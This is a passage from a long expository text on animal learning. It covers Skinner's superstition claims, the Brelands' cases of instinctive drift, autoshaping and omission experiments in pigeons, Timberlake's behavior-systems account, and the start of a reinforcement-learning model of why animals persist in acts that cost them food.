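Skinner stood by his observation in a passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection*, saying he was "quite sure" of it and describing how he had repeated it as a lecture demonstration, with rituals "of unpredictable topography." Skinner and his critics, Timberlake and Lucas, may have been watching much the same behavior. Timberlake and Lucas recognized nearly all of Skinner's rituals as parts of a routine their own pigeons shared. Some of their pigeons scratched more and others swung their necks more, so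 an observer who noted only the most striking thing each bird did would end up with a list of differences.

### The dancing chicken

The Brelands, the commercial trainers who named instinctive drift, met the same puzzle in a fairground exhibit. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes how they wanted a chicken only to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds before a feeder operated. More than half of the chickens began to scratch at the platform, and they scratched more persistently as the wait got longer. About another quarter developed other habits, such as pecking at spots. The Brelands dropped their plan and made the scratching the show. A bantam came out of a compartment, pulled a loop that started a four-note tune, stepped onto a disc and scratched at it about twice a second for 15 seconds, until the feeder operated. Spectators thought the bird had turned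 on a jukebox and was dancing.

The rule required only that the chicken hold the disc down for 15 seconds. It scratched about 30 times per performance and could make over 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a working day of about three hours. The scratching took effort, but the bird lost no food by it because the timer ran anyway. It also didn't interfere with the required behavior, since a chicken can scratch while staying on the disc. In both respects, the dancing chicken was better off than the Brelands' other problem animals, whose habits delayed their meals.

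The Brelands expected behaviorists to call the dance a Skinnerian superstition, a behavior rewarded by accident. They conceded that this was conceivable, though not for any of their other cases. But they also recognized that the dance may have been instinctive, since chickens and related birds scratch the ground in nature, often just before they eat.

Instinct explains the numbers better, because chance should not lead more than half of the chickens to the same act. A defender of Skinner could reply that if hungry chickens scratch a lot anyway, many of them will be scratching when the feeder operates, so accidental reinforcement will strengthen scratching in bird after bird. The pigeons that Timberlake and Lucas trained to turn or peck make that reply less convincing, because those acts were even more frequent at the start and still didn't last. According to Ingvarsson and Fernandez, when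 researchers gave ring-necked doves and chickens free food on a timed schedule, the doves behaved much like pigeons, while the chickens did almost nothing but scratch and peck at the floor. The best explanation is that food brought on the scratching and the long wait gave it time to appear. Accidental reinforcement may have helped to keep it going, and the Brelands did no experiment that would rule that out.

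### When earned food becomes free

If food maintains whatever behavior comes just before it, an animal that has been working for food should keep working after the food becomes free, because it will still be responding when many of the deliveries come. Several laboratories tested this with pigeons that had learned to peck a key for food on interval schedules. They then delivered food at similar times whether or not the birds pecked. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that pecking fell in many of these studies, often to near zero. The birds kept pecking in some experiments, but those experiments used colored or flashing lights, and a light that comes before food can make pigeons peck by itself.

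People are not much more superstitious, at least in the laboratory. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe an experiment in which 20 students could pull three levers while rewards arrived on a timer, and only three students developed a consistent ritual. In another experiment, three of nine participants temporarily responded more under free rewards, but the effect did not recur when the researchers repeated the condition.

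This matters to therapists, who sometimes treat self-injury or disruptive behavior by giving attention or treats on a timer, so that the person no longer has to misbehave to get them. Skinner's paper implies that the timer would reward some of the misbehavior by accident, which is probably why one listener at a 1997 conference dismissed the treatment as unrealistic. Ingvarsson and Fernandez cite a series of 27 consecutive cases in which the treatment generally worked for problem behavior that other people's reactions had maintained. Researchers have occasionally seen the timer strengthen the behavior it was meant to reduce, but those effects disappeared quickly once therapists withheld the reward for a few seconds after each instance.

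Some evidence still supports Skinner's account. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (2023), cite studies in which just three earned rewards were enough to keep an animal responding after rewards no longer depended on its responses. In their own experiment, six pigeons pecked at a blue key until either its light went off or food arrived. Either a peck or a timer caused this event. The birds then chose between two side keys, one correct if a peck had caused the event and the other if the timer had. They chose fairly accurately when the event was the light going off, but close to chance when it was food, even after extra training.

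A pigeon that can't tell earned food from free food might well repeat a useless act. However, the birds favored the right-hand key, whatever it stood for. If they generally treated food as their own doing, they should have favored the key for "caused by a peck" instead. Eating also took them away from the keys for three seconds, so some of their errors may have come from forgetting.

### Required, accidental or instinctive

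Skinner was right that free food delivered at fixed intervals produces vigorous, repetitive behavior that does nothing for the animal. Chickens scratch and pigeons bob at walls very reliably, so a letter in APS Observer's *Letter/Observer Forum* goes too far in claiming that responses that don't make food more likely do not occur reliably. But Skinner's explanation of where most of this behavior comes from has not held up. Chance pairings with food can strengthen an act, but the effect seems to be uncommon and short-lived, and it probably accounts for details of a ritual more often than for the ritual itself. The argument isn't quite over, since *Adjunctive behavior is not entirely dead, it just changed its name* (López-Tolsa and Pellón, 2024) cites a 2013 paper by Killeen and Pellón arguing that the activities animals fit in between meals are operants.

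A trainer who sees an animal perform an odd act before food first needs to know whether the food depends on the act. Calculating the contingency strength from a record of the session can mislead. Suppose a pigeon gets free grain every 15 seconds and bobs its head throughout the last five seconds of each wait. Food follows one in five of the seconds with bobbing and none of the seconds without it, so the contingency strength is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2. Bobbing has no effect on the food, but both depend on the clock. The trainer has to find waits in which the bird happened not to bob and check whether the grain still came on time.

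If it did, the act was unnecessary, and the remaining choice is between accident and instinct.

| | Required act | Accidentally reinforced act | Act that food brings on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal skips the act | No food | Food on time | Food on time |
| Other animals under the same rule | Any act that satisfies the rule | Different acts | Much the same act |
| The trainer cancels food whenever the act occurs | Act declines | Act declines | Act may persist |

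The last test is an omission contingency, a rule under which a response cancels the reinforcer. Timberlake and Lucas applied one to four untrained pigeons, which lost a feeding if they stayed near the feeder during the wait. All four began stepping and bobbing there anyway. One kept it up, one soon took to standing off to the side, and the other two gradually shifted to circling and to bobbing toward the middle of the chamber. The results were mixed, and the researchers said that such tests alone can't settle the cause. But accidental reinforcement cannot explain why the birds began a behavior that canceled their feedings.

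## Instinctive drift: what the Brelands saw

The pigeons that bobbed at the feeder wall lost feedings, but nobody had trained them to do anything else. Keller and Marian Breland had a more puzzling problem, because some of their animals learned a task, performed it well for food, and then took up another activity that brought less food.

The Brelands met in Skinner's laboratory at the University of Minnesota in the late 1930s and married in 1941. Marian was an undergraduate majoring in psychology and ancient Greek when they met, according to the University of Central Arkansas' *Keller Breland (1915–1965)*. In 1943 Keller was working with Skinner on a wartime project for the food company General Mills when the team shaped a pigeon to swipe at a ball. Skinner recalled in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11* that this sight persuaded Breland to give up good prospects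 in psychology for "the commercial production of behavior."

The Brelands bought a small farm in Minnesota, where Marian trained animals in the barn while Keller worked at a factory. Their company, Animal Behavior Enterprises, was in full operation by 1947 (University of Akron, *Animal Behavior Enterprises*). General Mills used its animal shows to advertise Larro livestock feed, and an act rented for about $350 plus shipping in 1955. That year the Brelands opened the IQ Zoo, an exhibit of trained animals in Hot Springs, Arkansas. *More Misbehavior of Organisms* (Bihm, Gillaspy and Abbott, 2010) points out that most of their projects were elsewhere. Their clients included fairs, businesses and the military.

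The acts had to work when the Brelands weren't there. In a 1951 paper (reprinted by CattleDog Publishing), they described sending three sets of bird acts around the United States with men trained for a day or two. The birds gave thousands of performances "without a single failure," apart from an occasional sluggish show by a bird that was ill or overfed. By 1961 the company had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, including reindeer, cockatoos and whales. That year the Brelands published *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, a paper on the acts that had gone wrong. Its title plays on that of Skinner's 1938 book, *The Behavior of Organisms*.

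### Coins, capsules and a baseball

The Brelands wanted a raccoon to put coins in a five-inch metal box, for a display of an animal saving its money. The raccoon was tame and eager, and they expected no trouble. They first fed it for picking up a single coin, which it learned easily. When they introduced the box, it struggled to let go of the coin. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it back out and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it and getting its food. Then the Brelands required two coins for each reward, and the raccoon spent seconds, sometimes minutes, rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing earned no food and greatly delayed each reward, but it kept getting worse, so the Brelands gave up on the display.

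Pigs had almost the same job. They had to carry large wooden coins several feet to a piggy bank, usually four or five coins for one helping of food. They learned this very quickly, and at first a pig would run to a coin, carry it to the bank and run back for the next. Weeks or months later, the pig would start dropping the coin on the way, pushing it along the ground with its snout, picking it up, tossing it in the air and dropping it again. Pushing at the ground with the snout is called rooting, and pigs do it to dig for food.

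The rooting developed in pig after pig and got worse every day. The Brelands suspected that the pigs weren't hungry enough, so they made them much hungrier, but the rooting grew stronger. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, which was too slow to earn enough food for the day.

The third case was a vending display. When a light came on, a chicken pulled a rubber loop to release a plastic capsule with a toy inside. The capsule rolled down a 16-inch slide and stopped near the end. The chicken then had to knock it off the slide to the customer with one or two straight pecks, and a feeder gave it food. Most chickens mastered this quickly, but about 20% failed. After pecking a few capsules off the slide, they began to grab capsules, drag them back into the cage and pound them on the floor. A bird got no food for a capsule it dragged in. Some birds dragged in more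 than half of the capsules, so they missed more than half of the available food.

The pounding almost never appeared in the first stage of training, when the trainer placed capsules on the slide and the birds only had to peck them off. It appeared after the birds had learned to pull the loop and the capsules came rolling toward them.

A moving object also caused the trouble in the baseball act. A chicken stood in a four-foot cage beside a miniature field and pulled a loop that swung a bat. If the ball got past the toy players and hit the back fence, a feeder at the far end of the cage operated, and the chicken ran there to eat. If not, the chicken tried again. The act worked until the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs. As soon as the ball moved, well-trained chickens jumped onto the field and chased it, pecking it in every direction and knocking it onto the floor. They had never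 been able to reach the ball, and chasing it never earned them food. The chasing was so disruptive that the Brelands put the cage back, though they don't say how many meals the birds missed.

The Brelands mention other failures in a line or less. Porpoises and whales swallowed the balls and inner tubes they were supposed to handle. Cats would not leave the feeder, and rabbits would not go to it. Hamsters in a glass case stopped working after four or five rewards. These descriptions are too short to show whether an instinctive act had replaced a trained one.

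### From the pigs to a theory

The Brelands' first argument was that if reward determined what the animals did, each animal should have settled on an easy way of getting its food, as psychologists' "law of least effort" predicted. Instead, some tossed a coin across the floor, which is harder work than carrying it, and others pounded a capsule, which is harder than pecking it once.

The Brelands thought the delay in food was even more damaging to the theory. The chicken lost no food by dancing, but a pig delayed its food by rooting its coins when it only had to put them in the bank.

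The hungrier pigs worked more slowly, which is a good reason to reject the simplest explanation for their dawdling, that they weren't hungry enough. However, the Brelands also mention that making hoofed animals hungrier generally didn't get much more effort out of them, so the pigs' failure to speed up might be part of that wider pattern. That pattern would not explain why the rooting grew stronger.

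The effort the new acts took, the delay they caused and the animals' hunger all count against the view that reward kept the acts going, but they don't show where the acts came from. The Brelands inferred the acts' origin from their resemblance to the way each species deals with its natural food.

| Act | When it began | Effect of greater hunger | Natural behavior the Brelands compared it to |
|---|---|---|---|
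| Raccoon rubs coins | When the trainers introduced the box | No test described | Rubbing and washing food, for example to get the shell off a crayfish |
| Pig roots coins | After weeks or months of good work | Stronger rooting | Rooting and shaking while getting food |
| Chicken pounds capsules | When the capsules began to roll | No test described | Breaking open seed pods or killing insects |
| Chicken chases ball | When the trainers removed the cage | No test described | No specific comparison |

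The Brelands drew a general principle from these cases, which they called instinctive drift. When an animal has strong instinctive behaviors close to the response it has learned, they wrote, its behavior will drift toward the instinctive ones as it keeps performing, even if this delays or prevents it from getting food.

The pigs fit the principle best. They had done the job properly, could still earn food by doing it, and gradually replaced carrying with rooting. The raccoon had trouble as soon as the trainers introduced the box, so it never had a long run of good performances to drift away from, although its rubbing did get worse. The baseball chickens changed their behavior as soon as the cage came off, which looks more like an instinct the cage had held in check than a gradual drift.

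The Brelands called the cases "a clear and utter failure of conditioning theory" and blamed three assumptions they thought behaviorists had tacitly made: that an animal comes to the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species are unimportant, and that an experimenter can condition any response to any stimulus about equally easily. They concluded that nobody can adequately understand, predict or control a species' behavior without knowing its instincts, evolutionary history and place in nature.

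The cases most directly challenge the assumption that all responses are equally easy to condition. A pig readily learns to carry a coin, but the behavior doesn't last as well as, for example, loop-pulling in a chicken. Comparing the pigs with the raccoon, which the Brelands did not do explicitly, gives the best evidence that species differences matter. Both species had to put coins in a container for food, and both ran into trouble when one reward required more than one coin, but the raccoon rubbed its coins and the pigs rooted theirs. A task that was simply too long or too dull would not obviously make each species fail in a way that resembled its own feeding. Anatomy explains some of the difference, since a pig has no hands to rub coins with, but not why the animals handled the coins so much.

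### A selection of failures

The Brelands chose their examples "more or less at random" from a large number of failures. They didn't say how many of their trained acts never broke down, so the paper cannot show how common drift is. Their business suggests that most acts held up well enough to rent out. They also worded the principle too strongly. They expected drift wherever strong instincts lie close to the trained response, yet about 80% of the chickens went on delivering capsules correctly.

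The paper gives few numbers. There was only one raccoon. The Brelands wrote that the rooting developed in "pig after pig," while the University of Central Arkansas' *Evolutionary Influences*, a teaching page on the company, attributes it to "some of the pigs." Neither gives a count. The figure for the chickens is also unclear. The Brelands reported that about 20% failed, but then wrote that "most chickens" began grabbing once the capsules rolled. They may have meant most of the birds that failed, or that many birds grabbed at first and then recovered.

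A bigger weakness is that the Brelands often changed two things at once and had no comparison group. When they asked the raccoon for a second coin, they doubled the work for each meal and also gave the animal something to rub the first coin against. When they took away the baseball cage, the chickens could reach the ball, and they were also loose in an unfamiliar space.

The order of training may have mattered too. In his 1966 essay *The Phylogeny and Ontogeny of Behavior* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014), Skinner described a rat with a task much like the raccoon's. It pulled a chain to release a marble, carried the marble in its forepaws to a tube and dropped it in. At first, the rat got food whenever it made a marble roll over any edge of the cage floor. The trainer then rewarded it only for using one side, then only for a small section of that side, and gradually raised that section until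 it became a tube. The rat therefore got food for parting with the marble from the start, whereas the raccoon first got food for picking up a coin. That early reward may be part of why the raccoon held on. It would not explain the rubbing, and a rat in a demonstration may not have worked long enough to drift. But the Brelands could have tested the idea by training a second raccoon in the reverse order.

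The Brelands identified instincts by their resemblance to natural behavior, but they saw each act first and looked for a match afterward. This weakens their evidence, because animals do so many things with food in the wild that an observer can find a natural counterpart for many odd acts. Predicting which act a new species will drift toward, or which objects will bring it on, would be more convincing.

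Still, the paper is much better evidence than most animal anecdotes. The Brelands had trained animals continuously for 14 years and were reporting what they had seen themselves. They had a strong commercial reason to make the acts work, yet they had to give up a display because of the raccoon. The rooting recurred in one pig after another, and the chickens' pounding was common enough for the Brelands to estimate its frequency. A documentary about the company shows a pig rooting during a trained act. We can safely conclude that some animals abandon well-learned acts for others that resemble feeding, and lose food as a result. It is less certain that instinct overpowers learning in general, or that conditioning plays no part in producing these acts. The next section covers experiments that separated the possible causes.

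### What Skinner accepted and what he disputed

Keller Breland described the effect to Skinner's group at Harvard in 1960, before the paper came out. Skinner later wrote that "we were impressed" and that, contrary to some claims, the group was far from disturbed (*Upon Further Reflection*, Chapter 11, B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2020).

Marian remembered a less friendly reception. In a 2001 interview with CattleDog Publishing, Marian, by then Marian Breland Bailey, called the reaction to the paper dramatic. She said biologists and anthropologists who disliked how mechanical modern psychology looked seized on it, as did psychologists who had been waiting for someone to study species differences again. Many behavior analysts thought the couple were abandoning their field, and at first Skinner did too, "but we made up with him." The two accounts are compatible if Skinner's group liked the observations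 it heard about in 1960 and he objected to the paper's attack on behaviorist theory a year later. But both are recollections by people defending their own side.

In a 1966 essay, Skinner quoted the Brelands' three assumptions and denied that any reputable student of animal behavior had ever held them. Even the behaviorist John B. Watson, who boasted that he could train any healthy infant to become a doctor or a thief, made that boast in a chapter about what people are equipped to do at birth, and he admitted in the same passage that he was going beyond his facts.

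This denial only partly answers the Brelands, who had called the assumptions tacit. A researcher can reject the blank slate when asked about it and still run a laboratory as if species did not matter. Skinner himself quotes the psychologist Frank Beach's complaint that a 457-page book called *The Behavior of Organisms* was based entirely on rats pressing bars. Skinner replied that biologists often learn general laws from one species, as Mendel did from the garden pea. That is a fair defense of starting with rats, but researchers still have to check whether the laws hold for other species, such as pigs.

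Skinner also explained why the problem seldom arose in laboratories. Experimenters choose signals the animal can perceive, rewards it wants and responses it can make easily and often. Different species then produce remarkably similar results, he wrote. His explanation supports much of what the Brelands had found in practice. A laboratory researcher can pick a response that suits the animal, but a commercial trainer often needs one that will amuse a crowd, such as a pig putting coins in a bank. Skinner accepted other limits on conditioning, noting that it is hard to teach a rat to let go of an object by rewarding it for letting go, a difficulty much like the one the Brelands had with the raccoon.

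Skinner pointed out that the Brelands had used only food as a reward for the pigs and the capsule chickens, so they couldn't be sure that working for food had brought out the feeding behavior. A pig that banked coins for water would have provided a comparison. He still found their conclusion "plausible" and "not disturbing," because control of behavior often passes from one cause to another.

Skinner disputed that instinct is generally stronger than learning. His counterexample, in which a learned habit disrupted an instinctive one, came from the wartime work on training pigeons to guide missiles. A hungry pigeon earned food on a schedule that produced very rapid pecking at a target. It began to peck at its food just as rapidly, too fast to pick up the grains, and started to starve.

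If Skinner's account is right, the slogan that learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior has exceptions. His account does less to undermine the Brelands' narrower claim about animals that handle objects to get food. It is also weaker evidence than the Brelands' evidence on pigs, because it concerns a single bird and Skinner gave no figures for its pecking or weight. Pigeons also feed by pecking, so the bird kept its natural movement and lost only the natural speed, whereas the pigs replaced carrying with a different act.

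The argument continued for decades. Midgley (1997) defends Skinner as holding a middle position that gives both inheritance and experience a role. In *Misbehavior*, Marian and her second husband, Bob Bailey (Bailey and Bailey, 1993), agree that the vast majority of behavior analysts had by then accepted instinctive behavior, though perhaps under another name, but maintain that many had once failed to see how much species differences mattered. The name was already contentious in 1961, when the Brelands used a footnote in their paper to reject the politer term "species specific" because several species may share an instinct.

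In the 2001 interview, Marian said that she and Keller had never meant the paper as a call to abandon operant conditioning. They had wanted people to watch how other species behave, a skill she believed psychologists had lost. She thought Keller, who was very outspoken, had probably put some things in a way that people misunderstood. Her summary is milder than the paper, which described an utter failure of conditioning theory and credited ethologists, who study animals' natural behavior, with doing more than recent laboratory work to improve the couple's training. But the Brelands also wrote in the paper that they meant to disparage only the philosophy behind conditioning, not its techniques. They kept using those techniques, and their company eventually trained more than 15,000 animals, well over half of them after the paper.

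## Why animals keep doing what costs them food

A pig trained to carry coins to a bank for food learns that delivering a coin brings a meal, which is operant learning, and that coins tend to appear shortly before meals, which is Pavlovian learning. If the Pavlovian learning leads the pig to treat a coin like food, it works against the operant learning, and the pig can lose meals even though it has learned the task. This could explain why the Brelands' pigs began to root the coins, which the Brelands attributed to instinct.

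To test this idea, an experimenter needs an object that signals food but isn't part of any task. The experimenter can then withhold the food whenever the animal touches the object. Two teams of psychologists had taken these steps by 1969, eight years after the Brelands' paper, though neither had set out to study misbehavior.

### Pecking a light that comes before food

Laboratories in the 1960s normally shaped each pigeon to peck a key before an experiment on pecking could begin. Brown and Jenkins (1968) tested whether pigeons would learn to peck without shaping. They lit the key, then offered grain from a feeder below it, 80 times in each of two sessions. The birds did not have to do anything to get the grain. By Lewon and Domjan's count, 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the lit key at least once, and most first did so between the 20th and 40th trials. Psychologists call the effect autoshaping.

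Grain that happens to follow a peck might strengthen pecking by accident, as in Skinner's account of his pigeons' rituals. Brown and Jenkins concentrated on when each bird first pecked, because grain cannot reinforce a peck before it happens. Pigeons that got the grain before the light, or got light and grain at unrelated times, did not reliably peck, so the light's pairing with food must have produced the first pecks.

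The later pecks are harder to interpret, because in the standard procedure a peck turned off the light and brought the grain at once. Brown and Jenkins also ran a test in which pecking did not do this. Wasserman (1973) points out in *The effect of redundant contextual stimuli on autoshaping the pigeon's keypeck* that 7 of the 12 birds in that test pecked very little or not at all. Some started and then stopped, and one bird's pecks soon moved off the key. So pairing a light with food gets nearly every pigeon to peck at least once, but not all of them continue.

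Sign-tracking is approaching and handling a signal of food because it has been paired with food. Some animals instead go to the place where the food will arrive, which is called goal-tracking. The kind of signal affects which they do. Lewon and Domjan describe an experiment in which rats approached the signal when it was a light, but went to the food cup when it was the sound of a clicker.

Wasserman found by accident how much pigeons need something to peck at. His six birds saw a key light up for eight seconds before each helping of grain, 60 times a day. He kept the chamber otherwise dark because he expected the key to stand out better that way. In the first week only one bird pecked it, on no more than 7% of any day's trials. The others had clearly noticed the signal. One walked to an upper corner and bobbed its head there, another held its head in the feeder opening, and a third swayed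 in front of the feeder, cooing. When Wasserman left a lamp on, the five birds that hadn't pecked the key all did so within two sessions.

He concluded that in a dark box the key lit up the whole chamber, so the change that predicted food had no particular location. With the lamp on, only the key changed. The birds in the dark box resemble Skinner's eight pigeons, which also had no local signal of food and developed individual rituals.

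Wasserman's records give another reason to doubt that accidental reinforcement drives the pecking. Four of the six birds pecked most in the first two seconds of the light and less as the grain became due. If the grain were strengthening whatever came just before it, their pecking should have increased instead. Accidental reinforcement may still explain why some birds' pecks wandered off the key, because grain followed a peck at the wall as reliably as a peck at the key.

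### When a peck cancels the meal

None of this pecking lost the birds any food. An experimenter can change that with an omission contingency, which withholds food when the animal responds. Lewon and Domjan trace the method to Sheffield, who used it with dogs that salivated at a signal. If a dog salivated before the food was due, it got none on that trial. A dog named Vicki went on salivating through 800 trials. A dog doesn't salivate in order to obtain food, so this may not seem surprising, but pecking a key was the behaviorists' standard example of an act that depends on its consequences.

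Williams and Williams (1969) lit a key for six seconds and then gave the pigeon grain. If the pigeon pecked the key, the light went off and the bird got no grain on that trial. Ten of the birds were under this rule from the start and had never earned grain by pecking. All ten began to peck, and nine kept pecking. Other birds, which had earned food by pecking earlier, slowed down only slightly when the rule changed and were still pecking after more than 1,000 trials.

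Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014) note in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* that only one bird, P19, collected more than 90% of the available grain. ("Negative automaintenance" means pecking that persists under the omission rule.) The other birds' pecking clearly lost them food. It shows the part of instinctive drift that is hardest to explain by reward, which is that an animal persists in behavior that loses it food. It isn't instinctive drift in the full sense, though, because the pigeons hadn't first been trained to leave the key alone and then lapsed.

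Williams and Williams tested whether the pigeons kept pecking because they had never learned what their pecks did. They added a second key that went on and off with the first but had no effect when pecked. The birds still pecked, but mostly at the harmless key, so they collected more grain. When the experimenters swapped the keys' roles without warning, the birds soon changed targets.

Another test used a key that stayed lit all the time and moved to a new position after each trial. Some pigeons pecked it when no other key was lit, but it did not draw them away from a key that came on just before the grain. To keep an animal from losing food, a harmless target apparently has to signal food about as well as the harmful one.

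Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance* (1972), measured the effect of the rule more carefully. Canceling a meal also weakens the pairing of light and food. If a pigeon pecks a red key on 40% of trials and loses the grain each time, the red light is followed by grain only 60% of the time, and the bird might peck less just because red has become a poorer signal. So Schwartz and Williams mixed in trials with a white key, on which grain came as often as the bird had obtained it on red trials, whether or not it pecked. The two keys were then equally good signals of food and differed only in the effect of a peck.

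All eight pigeons pecked the white key substantially more than the red one. They also preferred white when both keys were lit, and their behavior shifted when the experimenters reversed the colors. The omission rule therefore reduced pecking more than weaker pairing could explain, but didn't eliminate it. Each bird was sensitive both to what the light predicted and to the effects of its own pecks.

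### Two kinds of peck

In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* (1972), the same two psychologists timed how long each peck kept the key's switch closed, and found a difference that might explain why the omission rule affects some pecks and not others. Under that rule, nearly all pecks lasted less than 20 milliseconds. Pecks that earned food on ordinary schedules generally lasted two to five times as long. Rewarding some pecks and not others, called differential reinforcement, changed the number of long pecks but not the number of short ones.

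Schwartz and Williams proposed that short pecks are part of a pigeon's normal feeding and increase when food is around, while long pecks depend on their consequences. If so, the key switch had been recording two different acts as one response, much as it had recorded S19's flying kick as a peck.

This is hard to reconcile with their own experiment on the red and white keys. If pecks under the omission rule are nearly all short, and short pecks are insensitive to consequences, then the rule should not have reduced them. Perhaps the extra pecks at the white key were long ones that the grain had accidentally strengthened, since pecks at white did not cancel it. A bird's first pecks complicate the division too, because they were short under every procedure, including those that rewarded pecking. Duration is therefore at best an imperfect sign of what controls a peck.

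Another explanation is that pecking is entirely operant. Under the original rule a peck turned off the light, which might itself be rewarding. A few pigeons in one laboratory stopped pecking when pecks no longer turned the light off immediately, as this explanation predicts. But in Schwartz's *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking*, a peck left the light on and canceled only the grain, and the pigeons still pecked on 50% to 66% of trials. Turning off the light may encourage some birds to peck, but others peck even when it stays on.

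The strongest evidence that these pecks are part of feeding comes from an experiment comparing food with electric shock. In *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973), one key color signaled food and another signaled shock, and a peck prevented whichever was coming. If the pigeons had pecked according to the results, they should have pecked the shock key and left the food key alone. They did the reverse, losing food and taking shocks they could have avoided.

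### Why some pigeons stopped

Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen repeated the omission experiment in 2006 and reported the opposite result in *Negative Automaintenance Omission Training Is Effective*. Their pigeons pecked much less once pecks canceled the grain. They argued that the remaining pecking did not differ significantly from what is left after extinction, when the light is no longer related to food.

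The studies disagree partly because they judge the result by different standards. Williams and Williams expected pecking to disappear if every peck prevented a meal, but most of their birds kept pecking. Sanabria and colleagues asked whether omission works about as well as an ordinary way of eliminating a response, so they could count it as a success even if a modest amount of pecking persisted. But the birds also seem to have behaved differently. Lesaint and colleagues treat Sanabria's pigeons as similar to P19, the one bird in the 1969 experiment that lost hardly any food.

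The procedures also differed. In 1969 a peck turned off the light, whereas in 2006 the light stayed on for a fixed time and a bird could peck it repeatedly. If turning off the light rewards pecking, the 2006 pigeons had less reason to peck, which fits the results. But Schwartz's birds also had a light that stayed on, and they kept pecking on at least half of the trials, so the difference in procedure probably isn't the whole explanation.

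Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the two laboratories had different kinds of birds, mostly sign-trackers in 1969 and mostly goal-trackers in 2006. Rats do vary in this way. Some go to a lever that signals food and others go to the food tray, and the proportions can differ between suppliers, or even between colonies from one supplier. It is unknown whether the same is true of pigeons. Each experiment used so few birds that an unusual batch could easily change the result.

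The results also depend on what the equipment counts as a peck. Two of Wasserman's six birds repeatedly pecked at the key without triggering the switch, because one hit the plastic rim and the other stopped just short of the surface. Under an omission rule, these near misses would not cancel the food, so a pigeon might even learn to miss the key. It could keep pecking toward the light, collect all of its grain and appear in the data to have learned not to peck.

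Omission training may be much better at stopping contact with the key than at stopping the attraction to it. Eldridge and colleagues recorded pigeons' movements during omission training in 1987. According to Behaviorist Book Club's summary of *Topographical variations in behavior during autoshaping, automaintenance, and omission training*, the rule reduced the pecks, but the birds still leaned toward the key. *Nucleus accumbens core acetylcholine receptors modulate the balance of flexible and inflexible cue-directed motivation* (2023) reports separate scores for rats' bites, grabs and sniffs, because a count of lever presses can miss how a rat adjusts to the omission rule.

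Other species vary in whether they persist. Lesaint and colleagues cite rats and rabbits that behaved like the persistent pigeons. Guinea pigs went to the signal when touching it didn't lose them food, and to the food tray when it did. Only one of four squirrel monkeys kept pressing the key when this lost it food, and only in the early sessions. The monkeys still looked toward the key and sometimes approached it without touching it. They may have found it easier to stop because monkeys don't eat by pressing, whereas pigeons eat by pecking.

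### Rats that hunted ball bearings

These experiments used lights and levers, while the Brelands' animals had objects that rolled or that they could carry away. William Timberlake, a psychologist at Indiana University, studied that kind of misbehavior in the laboratory with two undergraduates, Glenda Wahl and Deborah King. *William Timberlake* (2019), a short biography by Arnet, describes their 1982 experiments, in which a rolling ball bearing signaled to a rat that food was coming. The rat fixed its attention on the ball, chased it like prey, caught it, turned it over and chewed it, rather than just going to wait for the food. Films of the chase were very popular at conferences.

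A rolling ball bearing moves like a small animal, though it doesn't taste or smell of food or look much like anything a rat eats. Its movement also came just before food. Timberlake and his students thought that the pairing with food made the rat ready to feed, and that the ball's motion led it to feed by hunting. Their explanation combined the Brelands' idea of instinct with Pavlovian learning. It also fits the Brelands' chickens, which began pounding when the capsules started to roll.

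Boakes and colleagues (1978) met the same kind of trouble when they required rats to deposit ball bearings to earn a reward. Midgley, Lea and Kirby (1989) had an algorithm do the shaping, using a fixed rule to decide which approximations to reward, and their rats chewed the ball bearings too. A human trainer might accidentally encourage chewing by rewarding a rat a moment too early, while the ball was still in its mouth. Using an algorithm makes a trainer's poor timing a much less likely cause.

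Timberlake had already tested a simpler Pavlovian theory, in which the animal treats a signal for food as if it were the food. Pigeons could not provide much of a test, because they peck a light as they peck grain. In 1975 Timberlake and Douglas Grant, another undergraduate, made the signal a live rat on a platform. If the theory was right, hungry rats should have tried to gnaw or bite the signal rat, and the experimenters stood ready to intervene. Instead, the hungry rats sniffed and explored it, as rats normally do with one another when they are looking for food. Timberlake and Grant had expected the sniffing, which makes their result more persuasive than the resemblances the Brelands noticed afterward.

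Timberlake used such results to develop what he called a behavior-systems account. An animal comes to an experiment with organized sets of behavior for tasks such as feeding or caring for young. Each set includes many acts and a sensitivity to the kinds of stimuli that normally trigger them. Food activates the feeding system, and the signal for food helps determine which feeding act the animal performs. For example, a rat will chase a moving ball that signals food but sniff another rat that signals it. On this view, a trainer who rewards one small act should expect related acts to appear too.

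As expected, the form of the behavior also depends on the reward. Rats lick and gnaw a lever that signals food, but Lewon and Domjan report that rats mostly sniffed and pawed one that signaled pleasant electrical stimulation of the brain. When the reward is access to a mate, an animal may try to copulate with the object that signals it. These findings partly answer Skinner's objection that the Brelands had used only food as a reward.

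Skinner had argued that misbehavior was rare in laboratories because experimenters chose responses that suited the animal. Timberlake argued that they had also used their knowledge of animals' natural behavior to design their equipment, without admitting it in their theories. He found that rats would learn to run down a straight alley even with no food at the end, and he attributed this to their tendency to follow trails and edges. On this account, experimenters had been crediting food for behavior that the alley itself encouraged.

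Like the Brelands' theory, the behavior-systems account needs predictions made in advance, such as the one about the live rat. It is also better at explaining which act will intrude than whether that act will displace the trained behavior. Most of the Brelands' chickens kept delivering toys, even though they had the same feeding system as the birds that pounded capsules.

### Adding up a plan and an attraction

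To predict when an animal will do the act that loses it food, a theory has to put the two influences on a common scale. Peter Dayan and colleagues did this in 2006 with a model from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent adjusts its behavior to get more reward. Lesaint and colleagues later built a more detailed version. Their simulated pigeon has a planning system, which learns what each act leads to, and an attraction system, which learns how closely each object is associated with food. The bird's tendency to do something depends on a weighted sum of the two systems' outputs.

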